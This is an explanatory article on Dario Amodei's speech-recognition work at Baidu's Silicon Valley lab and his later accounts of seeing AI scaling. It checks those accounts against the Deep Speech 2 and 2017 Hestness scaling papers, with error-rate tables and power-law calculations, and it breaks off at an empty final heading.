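# Dario Amodei's Work at Baidu and Account of First Seeing AI Scaling

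## How Amodei came to Baidu, and the speech system built there

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and a prominent believer in scaling, the view that AI systems improve predictably as developers train larger models on more data with more computation. He traces the belief to his first job in the field, at the Silicon Valley laboratory of the Chinese search company Baidu, where he worked on the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2. His account comes mostly from interviews he gave years later, but readers can compare it with the laboratory's papers and notes from the time.

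### From the retina to speech recognition

Amodei started out as a physicist. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, dates his turn to biology to 2006, when his father died of a rare illness. Within four years, a new treatment had taken that illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. At Princeton, Amodei left theoretical physics and joined Michael Berry's laboratory to study the retina, where researchers could record from a whole population of nerve cells and try to work out what each one did. He was dissatisfied with the available instruments, so he helped invent a better sensor. According to *Dario Amodei*, the Hertz Foundation's profile of its former fellow, his thesis, *Network-Scale Electrophysiology*, won the foundation's thesis prize.

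He then became a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's medical school under Parag Mallick, studying proteins in and around tumours to detect cancer that had begun to spread. Amodei told Big Technology that the problems there felt "beyond human scale" and would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, and that AI looked like the only technology that could close the gap. He therefore came to AI wanting to speed up biology, and this part of his account is not about larger networks or more data.

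Amodei considered founding a startup and leaned towards Google before Andrew Ng, who was assembling a team at Baidu, contacted him. His application puzzled the team because, as early member Greg Diamos recalled, they saw his background as biology, not machine learning. Then Diamos read the code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him, thinking that "anyone who can write this has got to be an amazingly good programmer". Diamos gave this account a decade later, but it fits the laboratory's needs, since much of its work was making hardware run fast. Amodei started in November 2014.

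### A laboratory already betting on scale

The laboratory was about six months old when Amodei arrived. On 16 May 2014 Baidu (2014) announced a research centre in Sunnyvale, California, and the appointment of Ng, a Stanford professor who had founded Google's deep learning team, as chief scientist. Adam Coates, a former postdoctoral researcher in Ng's Stanford group, ran the Silicon Valley AI Lab, or SVAIL. Big Technology puts Ng's budget at $100 million but doesn't say over what period. MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014) reported a plan to spend $300 million over five years, which also covered a development office on the same floor. The two figures probably measure different things, but either was generous for a group that Ng hoped would reach 70 people by the end of 2015.

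Ng's conviction about scale went back to Stanford. In the *Andrew Ng* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled a graph Coates had made at Stanford, which showed that learning algorithms became more accurate as they got larger. Ng said that this one chart persuaded him to propose the project that became Google Brain, although senior friends in the field told him that chasing scale was a bad career move.

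That account is also hindsight, but Ng was making the same case before Amodei arrived. In an August 2014 Forbes interview, *Inside Google Brain Founder Andrew Ng's Plans To Transform Baidu*, he said that scale had become the biggest bottleneck by late 2010 and that he had told the Google team, "Build the biggest neural network possible." He also called AI capital-intensive because a laboratory needed both data and computers, and said the data were harder to get.

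Alongside scale, the laboratory planned to pursue unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from raw data without a human supplying the right answers. Ng told Forbes it would be an initial focus. Deep Speech, however, needed a written transcript for every clip of audio. Ng said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his group in the early days of Google Brain had been right to emphasize scale, but that its emphasis on unsupervised learning had been wrong for the time.

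Coates told Y Combinator (2017) that the team hypothesized that a lack of scale might be the main thing holding speech recognition back, and that familiar ideas from the research literature would work much better with far more data and a much larger network. He told RE-WORK that work began in late 2014, and that some people outside Baidu doubted whether the team could gather enough data and whether such large models would be practical to deploy.

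The first results came out in December 2014, a month after Amodei joined, in *Deep Speech: Scaling up end-to-end speech recognition* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014). *Deep Speech* thanks Amodei for helpful conversations but does not list him among its eleven authors. The team wrote that earlier large-scale work had inspired them to look first for designs that would make efficient use of many GPUs (graphics chips that carry out many simple calculations at once), and only then to engineer the algorithms. They collected 5,000 hours of read speech from 9,600 speakers, when typical benchmarks offered between tens and several hundred hours. Public recordings brought the total to more than 7,000 hours. By mixing fresh background noise into the clips on every pass through the data, they trained on what they counted as more than 100,000 hours of new audio.

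Speech researchers score such systems by word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript as a percentage of the words spoken. Suppose someone says the ten words "please call carol at the office before noon this friday" and the machine returns "please call carol at office before new on this friday". It has dropped "the", put "new" for "noon" and added "on". Three errors in ten words make a WER of 30%.

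On a hard set of telephone conversations, the first Deep Speech had a word error rate of 16.0%, against 18.4% for the best earlier published system. Hannun and colleagues also reported a version trained on only 300 hours of speech instead of 2,300, which had an error rate of 25.9%. The extra data seems to have helped a lot, but it may not explain the whole difference, because the team got the 16.0% result by averaging the outputs of four somewhat larger networks. At the end of the paper, they wrote that they expected the approach to keep improving as computing power and datasets grew.

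The emphasis on data was perhaps not very unusual. Deborah Dahl, a speech technology consultant with no part in the project, commented in Speech Technology's *Baidu's Deep Speech Recognition Bests Google, Apple, and Bing* that more data is the biggest contributor to recognition performance. But when Harris (2015), in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, asked Ng what had changed in AI, Ng credited growth in computing power and data and called this "an unpopular opinion in academia". He compared large computers to a rocket engine and data to its fuel, and said that a team has to scale both together.

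Amodei's colleagues at Baidu had already committed the laboratory to the idea that bigger systems tend to do better, so he neither brought that idea with him nor had to discover it there. They had not yet established how regular the improvement was, or whether anyone could predict it.

### From sound to text in Deep Speech 2

Amodei's own project was the successor system. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) presented a recogniser for both English and Mandarin. He is listed first of 34 authors, but the order is alphabetical, according to a footnote, so his position is not evidence that he led the work. A speaker biography from his later years at OpenAI, in Microsoft Research's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*, describes him as having "helped to lead" the project, which suggests that he shared the leadership.

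Older speech recognisers worked in stages. Engineers chose which features of the sound to measure, an acoustic model matched those features to the basic sounds of the language, a pronunciation dictionary linked the sounds to words, and a search program looked for the most plausible sentence. Each stage needed its own specialists. Coates told Y Combinator that for Chinese, someone had to think through the tones and how to break up the sounds. Neural networks had already improved these systems, mostly through the acoustic model, but the other stages still depended on hand engineering. Deep Speech 2 replaces most of the stages with a single network trained "end to end", from audio to letters. This made it a good place to look for effects of scale, since extra data could improve nearly the whole system at once.

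The network's input is a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's power at each pitch in each short slice of time. In the first Deep Speech system, each slice lasted 20 milliseconds and a new one began every 10.

Convolutional layers process the grid first. They slide small filters across it and respond to local patterns wherever they occur, which helps with differences between voices. The filters can also move more than one slice at a time, which shortens the sequence for the slower layers above. On noisy speech, three layers of filters that spanned both time and pitch cut the WER by 23.9% compared with one layer that spanned only time.

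Next come the recurrent layers. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence step by step and carries information from one step to the next. At step t a simple recurrent layer computes

h_t = f(W·x_t + U·h_(t−1) + b)

where x_t comes from the layer below and h_(t−1) is the layer's own output one step earlier. The function f turns negative values into zero and caps large ones at 20. W, U and b hold parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the count of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Each recurrent layer in the main research models runs over the clip forwards and backwards and adds the two results, so later sounds can help to settle earlier ones. The best English model had three convolutional layers, seven recurrent layers and an output layer, with about 100 million parameters in all.

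At each step the output layer gives a probability for every character. In the basic English version, these are the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no new character. The best English model also uses pairs of letters so that it can take fewer steps. The Mandarin version chooses among about 6,000 characters.

Training such a network raises an awkward problem. A transcript gives the words of a clip but not the moment at which each letter sounds, and marking those moments by hand for thousands of hours would be hopeless. The team used a method from 2006, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which removes the need. Take the word "cat" and a clip of five steps. With "_" for the blank, the network might output "cca_t", "c_aat" or "_cat_". Merging repeated letters and then deleting blanks turns all three into "cat", as it does for 25 other sequences. CTC adds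 up the probabilities of all 28, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the sum:

L(x, y) = −log Σ_ℓ Π_t p(ℓ_t | x)

Here x is the audio, y is the correct transcript, and ℓ runs over every sequence that reduces to y. Training lowers the loss by making the correct transcript more probable, regardless of its timing.

The raw output tends to be right by ear and wrong on the page. The first Deep Speech network wrote "bostin" for "boston", and turned a question that began "are there any tickets" into "arther n tickets". A separate language model helps here. It estimates how likely a string of words is from how often short sequences occur in ordinary text, in this case 250 million lines from the web. The system then searches for the transcript y with the highest combined score:

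Q(y) = log p_ctc(y | x) + α·log p_lm(y) + β·(number of words in y)

The team tuned the weights α and β on speech kept out of training. The language model reduced the WER of one nine-layer English network from 14.93% to 9.52%, a relative cut of 36%, compared with 48% for a five-layer network. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the network with more recurrent layers had learned more of the language on its own.

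### Data, compute and the power law

The English system learned from 11,940 hours of transcribed speech, and the Mandarin system from 9,400 hours. Baidu owned 8,600 of the English hours. Coates told Y Combinator that the laboratory could cheaply hire people through crowdsourcing services to read books aloud. Of Baidu's English hours, 3,600 came from long recordings with unreliable transcripts. The team cut these recordings into short clips and filtered them, which lowered the transcripts' word error rate from 17% to 5% while keeping more than half of the clips.

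Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, was the other large requirement. Training one model took tens of exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations), which would have taken a single GPU three to six weeks. Spreading the work over 8 or 16 GPUs cut this to between three and five days. Bryan Catanzaro, the laboratory's first employee after Ng and Coates, described to The Next Platform a cluster of more than 100 machines built around Nvidia's Titan X cards, which cost about $1,000 each. When a run takes a few days instead of a month, a group can train the same system repeatedly at different sizes and plot a curve of the results, rather than rely on a general belief in scale.

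The curve in question is a power law. If E is the error and m is the quantity that the experimenter increases, such as hours of speech or number of parameters, then

E = a·m^(−b)

with a and b constants that the experimenter fits to the measurements. Multiplying m by a fixed factor always multiplies E by a fixed factor. Take a = 400 and b = 0.5, numbers that keep the arithmetic easy and have nothing to do with Baidu's. At 100 hours of data the error is 40%, at 400 hours 20%, and at 1,600 hours 10%. Every fourfold increase in data halves the error, so the gains continue but each one costs four times as much data as the last. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes the points fall on a straight line of slope −b, which an experimenter can extend to sizes that nobody has yet tried. Amodei and colleagues used the term "power law" in December 2015 for the way their English error fell as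 training hours grew.

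## What Deep Speech 2 and a 2017 Baidu study measured

The power law in the Deep Speech 2 paper rests on one experiment. Amodei and colleagues drew random samples of 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% from their English recordings, then trained the same network design, with nine layers and 68 million parameters, on each sample and on the full set. Each run made at most 20 passes through its data and usually stopped sooner, depending on the error on speech held back from training. They tested the networks on two sets of 2,048 clips, one mostly of people reading aloud and the other much noisier.

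| Hours of training speech | WER, ordinary speech | WER, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

Amodei and colleagues wrote that the error fell as a power law on both sets, by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. The error was always higher on noisy speech, by a fairly steady proportion, so they thought extra data helped easy and hard cases equally. They concluded that a speech recogniser would keep improving with more transcribed speech. They also suspected that adding new speakers, rooms and microphones would help much more than adding hours at random, but they didn't have the labels to check this.

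### A line that bends

The exponents, fits and projections that follow are calculations from these error rates, and Amodei and colleagues did not print them. On ordinary speech, the error fell by 53% between 120 and 1,200 hours, and by 39% between 1,200 and 12,000. In the formula E = a·m^(−b), that gives

b = −log₁₀(13.80 / 29.23) ≈ 0.33 from 120 to 1,200 hours

b = −log₁₀(8.46 / 13.80) ≈ 0.21 from 1,200 to 12,000 hours

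A true power law would have the same b throughout. A straight line through the results for the two smallest datasets, extended to 12,000 hours, predicts an error of 6.5%, well below the 8.46% that the team measured. Halving the error takes about 8 times as much data at the earlier rate and about 26 times as much at the later rate. Starting from 12,000 hours, the later rate would require about 310,000 hours, or 35 years of continuous speech.

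The exponent for the noisy clips also drops, from 0.35 to 0.23, but within the last tenfold increase it varies (0.17, 0.27, 0.23) instead of falling steadily as it does on ordinary speech (0.24, 0.22, 0.17). With only five points, some of the bend could be chance.

Still, a curve with a floor fits the ordinary speech very well. Take

E = 5.6 + 23.6·(hours / 120)^(−0.46)

with the three constants chosen to match the results at 120, 1,200 and 12,000 hours. The formula then gives the errors at 2,400 and 6,000 hours to within about 0.1 of a percentage point, although neither went into the fit. (The same procedure works less well on noisy speech, where it misses the 2,400-hour result by 1.4 points.) If the floor of 5.6% is real, no amount of extra data would have halved this network's error, and the 26-fold estimate is optimistic.

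One likely reason for such a floor is that the network never grew. With a fixed number of parameters it can represent only so many of the patterns in speech, and past some point more recordings do little for it. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put this into a formula. If D is the amount of data and N the number of parameters, then approximately

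E = a·D^(−α) + b·N^(−β) + c

where c is the error that remains however large both become. When N stays the same, the last two terms add up to a constant, and the error sinks towards that constant as D grows. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula on images and text, not speech, so it explains how the bend could arise but is no proof of what happened at Baidu. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, in a passage quoted in the blog post *The Final "Ilya's Papers to Carmack" Paper*, also reports diminishing returns when either data or model size grows alone.

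Bad transcripts could contribute to the floor too, since filtering had not removed every error from the text of Baidu's long recordings.

### Larger and deeper networks

Amodei and colleagues tested model size separately. They widened a network's layers while keeping the number of layers fixed, using gated recurrent units (GRUs), a more complex type of recurrent layer that learns how much to keep from earlier steps. On ordinary speech, the error fell from 10.59% with 18 million parameters to 9.06% with 38 million, 8.54% with 70 million and 7.78% with 100 million. On noisy speech, it fell from 21.38% to 14.17%. They wrote that the system improved consistently with size, but they did not claim a power law. The ordinary-speech figures give little support for one, because the exponent varies from 0.21 to 0.10 to 0.26 between successive sizes.

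In the comparison, a network with simple recurrent layers and 70 million parameters had an error of 8.44%, almost the same as that of the 68-million-parameter network in the data experiment. Enlarging the simple recurrent network to 100 million parameters reduced the error to 7.73% with no new recordings, so the bend that looked like a limit on data was probably due in part to the network's size.

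Deep Speech 2 also compared networks of different depths, all with 38 million parameters, so the deeper networks had narrower layers. The effect of depth depended on batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network at a steady average and spread during training.

| Recurrent layers | WER without batch normalisation | WER with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.55% | 14.40% |
| 3 | 11.61% | 10.56% |
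| 5 | 10.77% | 9.78% |
| 7 | 10.83% | 9.52% |

Going from five recurrent layers to seven reduced the error slightly with batch normalisation, but did not help without it. For the shallowest network, batch normalisation increased the error. GRU networks of the same total size did best with five recurrent layers, with an error of 7.79%. The error rose to 8.19% with seven, which Amodei and colleagues attributed to the layers having become too thin.

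Increasing the number of recurrent layers from one to seven cut the batch-normalised networks' error by 34% with no increase in parameters. The GRU networks' error fell by 27% when their parameter count grew more than fivefold. The results favour bigger networks, but design mattered about as much as size over the range the team tried, and a deeper network was only better if they could train it properly.

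The final English system combined all of these changes. Its error rate on 3,300 varied clips from Baidu was 13.59%, compared with 24.01% for the first Deep Speech. Amodei and colleagues also paid people to transcribe the public test sets, and counted the better of two attempts at each clip. The system beat them on three of four sets of read speech, including one of Wall Street Journal articles, where its error rate was 3.60% and theirs was 5.03%. It did much worse than they did in real background noise, with 21.79% against 11.84%. These results were impressive for 2015, but they are weaker evidence about scale than the controlled comparisons because so much changed at once.

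### Compute as speed

Deep Speech 2 includes no curve of error against compute. Its data experiment increased data and compute together, because 20 passes through 12,000 hours of recordings take a hundred times as much calculation as 20 passes through 120 hours. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of new recordings from the benefit of more training. The paper includes training curves that show how quickly networks learned with and without batch normalisation, but it doesn't systematically test how the final error depends on the length of training.

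Deep Speech 2 discusses compute mainly in terms of speed, describing the engineering that cut training runs from weeks to days. Doubling the number of GPUs roughly halved the time for one pass through the data, and moving the CTC calculation onto the GPUs saved 95 minutes per pass in English. These results did not provide a rule for how much accuracy a given amount of compute would produce.

### The wider test of 2017

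Baidu researchers returned to the subject in December 2017, after Amodei had left. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) looked for power laws in speech recognition, machine translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character of a text) and image classification. Two of the nine authors, Sharan Narang and Greg Diamos, had also worked on Deep Speech 2.

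The 2017 study dealt with the main weakness of the earlier experiment. For each task, the researchers took a leading type of network, shuffled the training data and cut it into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, with the largest hundreds of times bigger than the smallest. For each subset, they searched for the model size and settings that gave the lowest error on a fixed set of held-back examples. They then plotted the best result at each data size, so the network grows along with its data on the resulting curve. The experiments used roughly 50 years of GPU time.

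The error followed a power law on every task, but the steepness varied a lot. Hestness and colleagues write the exponent with its minus sign, so their −0.3 corresponds to b = 0.3 above. The last column of the table is calculated from their exponents.

| Task | What they measured | Exponent | Fall per tenfold increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, Deep Speech 2 type | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% |
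| Speech, attention-based type | Wrong characters | −0.296 | 49% |
| Images | Wrong labels | −0.309 | 51% |
| Translation | Wrong word pieces | −0.128 | 26% |
| Text, by character | Prediction loss | −0.094 | 19% |
| Text, by word | Prediction loss | −0.066 to −0.070 | 14–15% |

Hestness and colleagues summarised the usual range of exponents as −0.07 to −0.35. The rows use different measures, so they are not strictly comparable (a 14% fall in prediction loss is not equivalent to 14% fewer wrong labels). But speech does seem to have been a good place to notice the effect, since each tenfold increase in data halved the error. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and the team had no explanation for the smaller ones it found.

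The 2017 study's speech tests used the same English recordings as Deep Speech 2, but without a language model to correct the output. From 120 to 12,000 hours, the 2015 results give an average exponent of about −0.27, close to the 2017 study's −0.299. The earlier power-law claim therefore describes speech recognition reasonably well, even though the 2015 curve was not very straight.

Hestness and colleagues also trained some speech networks of fixed size, and the small ones stopped improving early. A network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860. If a similar ratio held for larger networks, one with 68 million parameters would level off somewhere between 7,000 and 10,000 hours, which is within the range of the 2015 experiment. This is a long extrapolation from two small networks of a somewhat different design, but it is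 consistent with the other evidence.

Translation gave a similar result. Two networks of fixed size followed curves that had exponents of −0.360 and −0.300 and leveled off at a floor, while the curve for the best size at each step had an exponent of only −0.128. A network of fixed size can therefore appear to learn quickly at first and then slow down sharply, even though the underlying trend is much more gradual. This effect may partly explain the steep fall between 120 and 1,200 hours in the Deep Speech 2 data.

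Model size is only part of the explanation. The larger Deep Speech 2 networks also deviated from the straight line on the biggest datasets, and Hestness and colleagues found that large networks were harder to train on large datasets. In their language models, adjusting the training settings closed much of the gap.

Their most surprising result was that changing the type of network or the training algorithm moved the whole curve up or down but left its slope nearly the same. In E = a·m^(−b), a better design lowers a but leaves b almost unchanged. The two speech systems in the table worked quite differently but had almost identical exponents. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent.

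With the speech exponent, a design that lowers the error curve by 10% still helps as much as about 42% more data. By the same rough conversion, the 34% reduction in error that Amodei and colleagues got from added depth was equivalent to about four times the data. But a better design gives its gain only once, while the slope continues to apply as the dataset grows.

Hestness and colleagues did not expect the straight line to go on forever in either direction. They divided the curve into three regions:

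- With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. Their image classifiers stayed close to chance until they had about 25 pictures of each kind of object.
- In the middle is the power-law region, where the straight line holds.
- Eventually the error reaches a level that no model can improve on, because the input is ambiguous or some of the labels are wrong. They had seen this only in toy problems, not in any of the four real tasks.

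The 2017 study also measured how large the best model was for each amount of data. For text and images, the best model size grew more slowly than the dataset. In the main word-prediction test, ten times the data called for about five times the parameters. The speech tests covered too few sizes to show how the best size grew. The study suggested that engineers could use such curves to forecast how much compute a target accuracy would need, but it did not plot error against compute.

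### Was Baidu first?

In late 2024, people cited these papers in a debate over whether Baidu had discovered scaling laws before OpenAI, whose 2020 paper made the term famous. In the TIME article *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, Booth (2024) credited Baidu's researchers with showing in 2017 that more data and computing power improved AI in mathematically predictable ways, and wrote that OpenAI later noticed the same trend. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a repost of a South China Morning Post article, connects the renewed debate to a podcast in which Amodei recalled seeing the pattern at Baidu in 2014.

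Baidu has a good claim to have been first on data. Its researchers published a power law for speech in 2015 and power laws for four kinds of task in 2017, before OpenAI's paper came out in 2020. But Booth gives the 2017 study a little too much credit by mentioning computing power. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes scaling laws as the predictable fall of a model's training loss with model size, dataset size and compute. By that definition, Baidu had measured the effect of data thoroughly and of model size in part, but had no law for compute.

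Baidu was also not the first to find a power law in data. Hestness and colleagues cited both the Deep Speech 2 experiment and an older study, Banko and Brill's *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), as precedents for their own. Banko and Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using larger and larger parts of a billion-word collection of text. According to Hestness and colleagues, the error in that study also seems to follow a power law. The study predates Deep Speech 2 by 14 years and did not involve deep learning.

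In 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues, most of them at MIT, published a formula that combined data and model size, which they believed was the first of its kind. They used it to predict the error of full-sized image and text models from versions with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. Their predictions were typically within 5%. They also pointed out that the Baidu study by Hestness and colleagues had shown that a power law in data existed, but that finding the right model for each point on the curve had required a computationally expensive search at full scale.

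Baidu therefore preceded OpenAI in reporting the broad power law in data, but not the complete set of relations that people now call scaling laws. Dividing the credit between the two companies is also odd, since Amodei co-wrote both the 2015 Baidu paper and the 2020 OpenAI paper.

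## What Amodei says the speech work showed

Amodei has described the speech experiments at length in two podcast interviews and briefly for a profile, each most of a decade after the events. He gave the fullest account in August 2023, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, when Patel asked how far back his views on scaling went. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, contains the second account. Alex Kantrowitz's July 2025 profile for Big Technology includes a few lines on the subject.

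### Beginner's luck

On both podcasts Amodei called what happened at Baidu something like "beginner's luck". He told Fridman that people in the field were always saying they lacked the right algorithms and hadn't worked out how to match the human brain. As a newcomer, he wondered what would happen if the team made the laboratory's recurrent network for speech bigger, gave it more layers and trained it on more data.

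He also credits the assignment, telling Patel that Baidu simply asked him and his colleagues to build the best speech recogniser they could, and that they had plenty of data and GPUs. A postdoctoral researcher, by contrast, has to come up with an idea that seems clever and new, and so has little reason to spend months enlarging a known design. At Baidu, a lower error rate counted however the team achieved it. This explanation is perhaps the most convincing part of his account, because it doesn't depend on his memory of the results.

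The laboratory probably mattered more than the word "luck" implies, though. Ng and Coates had organised it around scale before Amodei arrived, so a new employee there was quite likely to try a bigger network. That may also explain a small inconsistency between the interviews. Amodei told Patel that he didn't know his approach was unusual, but he told Fridman that everyone was complaining about missing algorithms. He could have heard the complaints and still thought scaling was normal, since it was normal where he worked.

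He seems to like this kind of explanation in general. In the podcast that accompanied Kantrowitz's profile (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he said that "not knowing anything often leads you to make better predictions". He was talking about business and open-source software, but the same idea may have shaped how he remembers 2014.

### Turning the dials

Amodei told Patel that he was "just fiddling with some dials". He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, and checked how long it took to overfit, or start memorising its training clips instead of learning patterns that carry over to new speech. He also added new data and repeated it fewer times. Training once on 10,000 hours of speech takes about as much computation as training ten times on 1,000 hours, but it gives the network far more variety and less chance to memorise.

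He said he saw "very consistent patterns". He told Fridman that the models kept getting better with more data, larger size and longer training.

The Deep Speech 2 paper supports Amodei's claims about data, model size and, to some extent, extra layers. His own account is the only source for his claims about longer training and how often to repeat the data. He told Fridman that models had sometimes seemed to stop improving because of numerical problems, until researchers found a fix. He gave no example, but the deeper Baidu networks that needed batch normalisation would be a fair one.

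Amodei said he thought of these as "independent dials". Later in the same interview he compared network size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops if any of them runs out. The dials match how the team ran its experiments in 2015, but the shrinking gains from data seem to fit the chemical reaction better.

### A conclusion about speech only

Patel asked what had made Amodei think that steady progress in speech meant steady progress in everything. Amodei replied that he had at first assumed the pattern was "just true for speech or for this narrow class of models". He similarly told Fridman he had thought it might be "one particular quirk". He said he gradually came to believe the pattern was general between 2014 and 2017, as he met Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, and saw similar results in other kinds of system.

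This part tends to drop out of shorter versions. In Big Technology's profile, Amodei says the Baidu work "had a big impact on me, because I saw these very smooth trends". Kantrowitz then moves straight on to the scaling laws and describes Amodei as perhaps their purest believer among the leaders of AI research. A reader could easily come away thinking that he left Baidu already convinced that scale would lead to general AI, which neither of the longer interviews supports. (Kantrowitz also writes that the team's paper showed a direct link between model size and performance, but its power law was for data.)

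The narrow conclusion was sensible at the time. Amodei had seen a few kinds of network learn one task, transcribing speech, from recordings with correct transcripts. A falling error rate on that task gave him little reason to expect that a bigger network would also learn to translate or reason. His admission makes the account somewhat easier to believe, because someone embellishing the story would have been tempted to claim the larger insight from the start.

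### Earlier interviews

Patel's interview appears to be the first detailed public telling. In three earlier interviews, the emphasis was elsewhere.

Robert Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei in July 2017 for *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, when Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI. Wiblin asked why he had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about the ways machine learning systems can go wrong. Amodei drew a lesson from speech recognition, that neural networks are "very unevenly powerful". A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech might transcribe an American perfectly and do terribly with a British or Indian speaker. Training on a wider range of accents would help, but he worried about failures that came without warning.

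This is consistent with the later story. The average error can fall smoothly while one group of speakers still gets very poor results, and Amodei's remedy was itself a kind of extra data. Wiblin was also asking mostly about safety and careers, so it isn't surprising that the dials never came up. Still, less than two years after the Deep Speech 2 paper, the lesson Amodei chose to share from speech was about reliability. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017), an episode from that November, also centred on safety.

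By March 2022 Amodei was running Anthropic and discussing scaling in public. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he explained that each doubling of a language model's size lowers its prediction error by a steady amount. But when describing how he came into AI, he talked about results from Google Brain and about AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and did not mention speech.

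The Baidu story seems to have become prominent only after scaling was famous and Amodei led a company that depended on it. He may now see the speech work as more of a turning point than he did in 2015, but the timing is no reason to think he made the story up.

### Notes from the spring of 2015

The best evidence of Amodei's thinking at the time is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Amodei advised, spoke with the three researchers on 21 March and 28 April 2015 while it was looking into machine learning. Amodei had been at Baidu for about five months, and the Deep Speech 2 paper would not appear for more than seven months. The document is Open Philanthropy's summary, not a transcript, and it leaves much of the material unattributed.

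One section covers Amodei's work. It puts the error rate of the best speech recognisers at about 30% in noisy conditions and 6–7% in clean ones, and suggests that many more people might use a product with a rate four times lower. Several routes to a lower error rate follow:

- better data, including more transcribed speech, recordings with added noise and quality control
- network size, which Open Philanthropy treats mainly as the problem of making a large network run fast across many GPUs
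- small changes to the architecture, such as different numbers of layers
- large changes to the architecture, such as the move to recurrent networks

All of these appear as options, with no suggestion that data and size matter more than the rest. The small changes include the number of layers and the number of units in each layer, two of the things Amodei later remembered adjusting. Open Philanthropy wrote that researchers had done little systematic thinking about such changes and that making them was "more of an art than a science right now". That is slightly at odds with "very consistent patterns", although a researcher can know that extra layers usually help without having a method for choosing how many.

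The section also describes a typical routine that sounds more like debugging than a scaling experiment. Researchers build a system, test it, look at its mistakes, guess at the causes and make a change.

The summary also has no estimate of how much data it would take to cut the error by a factor of four. The power law the team published in December implies roughly 500 times as much. If Amodei already had a rule like that in the spring, this would have been a natural place to use it, though the summary could easily have left it out.

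The closest thing to a scaling view is in a passage on recent progress. Open Philanthropy wrote that researchers had learned that, with enough computing power and data, they could use supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) for many tasks that people had thought extremely hard. The passage names no speaker, so it could reflect Olah's or Steinhardt's view as easily as Amodei's. The document also lists 22 areas where the next five years or so might bring interesting progress, and "big data" is one of them, next to new architectures. It suggests that other methods could become more important later, as the easy gains from supervised learning ran out. It contains no prediction that larger networks and more data would by themselves produce general abilities.

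Under a heading with Amodei's name, Open Philanthropy recorded a concern that some people in industry felt pushed towards small, incremental projects. It added that it might be better if they had more chances to try "conceptually different approaches to building deep learning systems", or to combine neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The remark fits well with Amodei's later statement that he thought the pattern might be limited to speech, and someone who already believed that scale was nearly enough would probably have put it differently.

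### What his colleagues remember

Greg Diamos, who had urged the laboratory to hire Amodei, has given the most detailed supporting account. He told Big Technology that scaling was "the most significant discovery I've seen in my life". He had said more in March 2024 in *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers*, a podcast segment from the software company Nutanix.

In that version, the first clear evidence came from Jesse Engel, a materials scientist on the team. Engel ran sweeps, training a system many times while changing one setting after another. One sweep produced a plot that seemed to show that the recogniser's accuracy depended in a simple, regular way on the amount of data and the size of the model. Diamos later took over a group of about 40 researchers and set out to test whether the effect was real. The group spent about a year trying to reproduce it with images, other speech systems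 and language models, and "absolutely could not break it". That work became the 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues.

MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, a conference biography, credits Diamos with discovering scaling laws at Baidu and writing the first paper on them two years before OpenAI. He therefore has a stake in this history, and his crediting Engel with the original plot is more believable because he gains nothing by it. Engel and Sengupta also presented the team's poster on Deep Speech 2, which had panels headed "Data Scaling" and "Model Size", but this doesn't show that they produced the results.

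Diamos's memory for dates is less reliable. He thought the study came out in 2016, a year too early.

Diamos said that Amodei in particular "really got it", meaning the implications of the result, and went on to apply it to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. This supports the view that Amodei took scaling seriously before most people did, but it doesn't make clear when he began to. Diamos made the remark after describing the year of follow-up experiments, and Amodei had left Baidu before the resulting study was published. Diamos also makes stronger claims about the result than any Amodei says he believed at Baidu. He calls it a "repeatable recipe for intelligence" and says there is a theoretical explanation for it, whereas Amodei told Patel that scaling was still "almost entirely an empirical fact".

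In *Focus on the future, learn from the past*, Ng writes that his Baidu team showed performance improving along a straight line on a log-log scale as a model grew, and he calls this a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws. He doesn't mention Amodei in that passage. Like Kantrowitz, he refers to model size, although the published power law was for data.

### Did anyone measure it?

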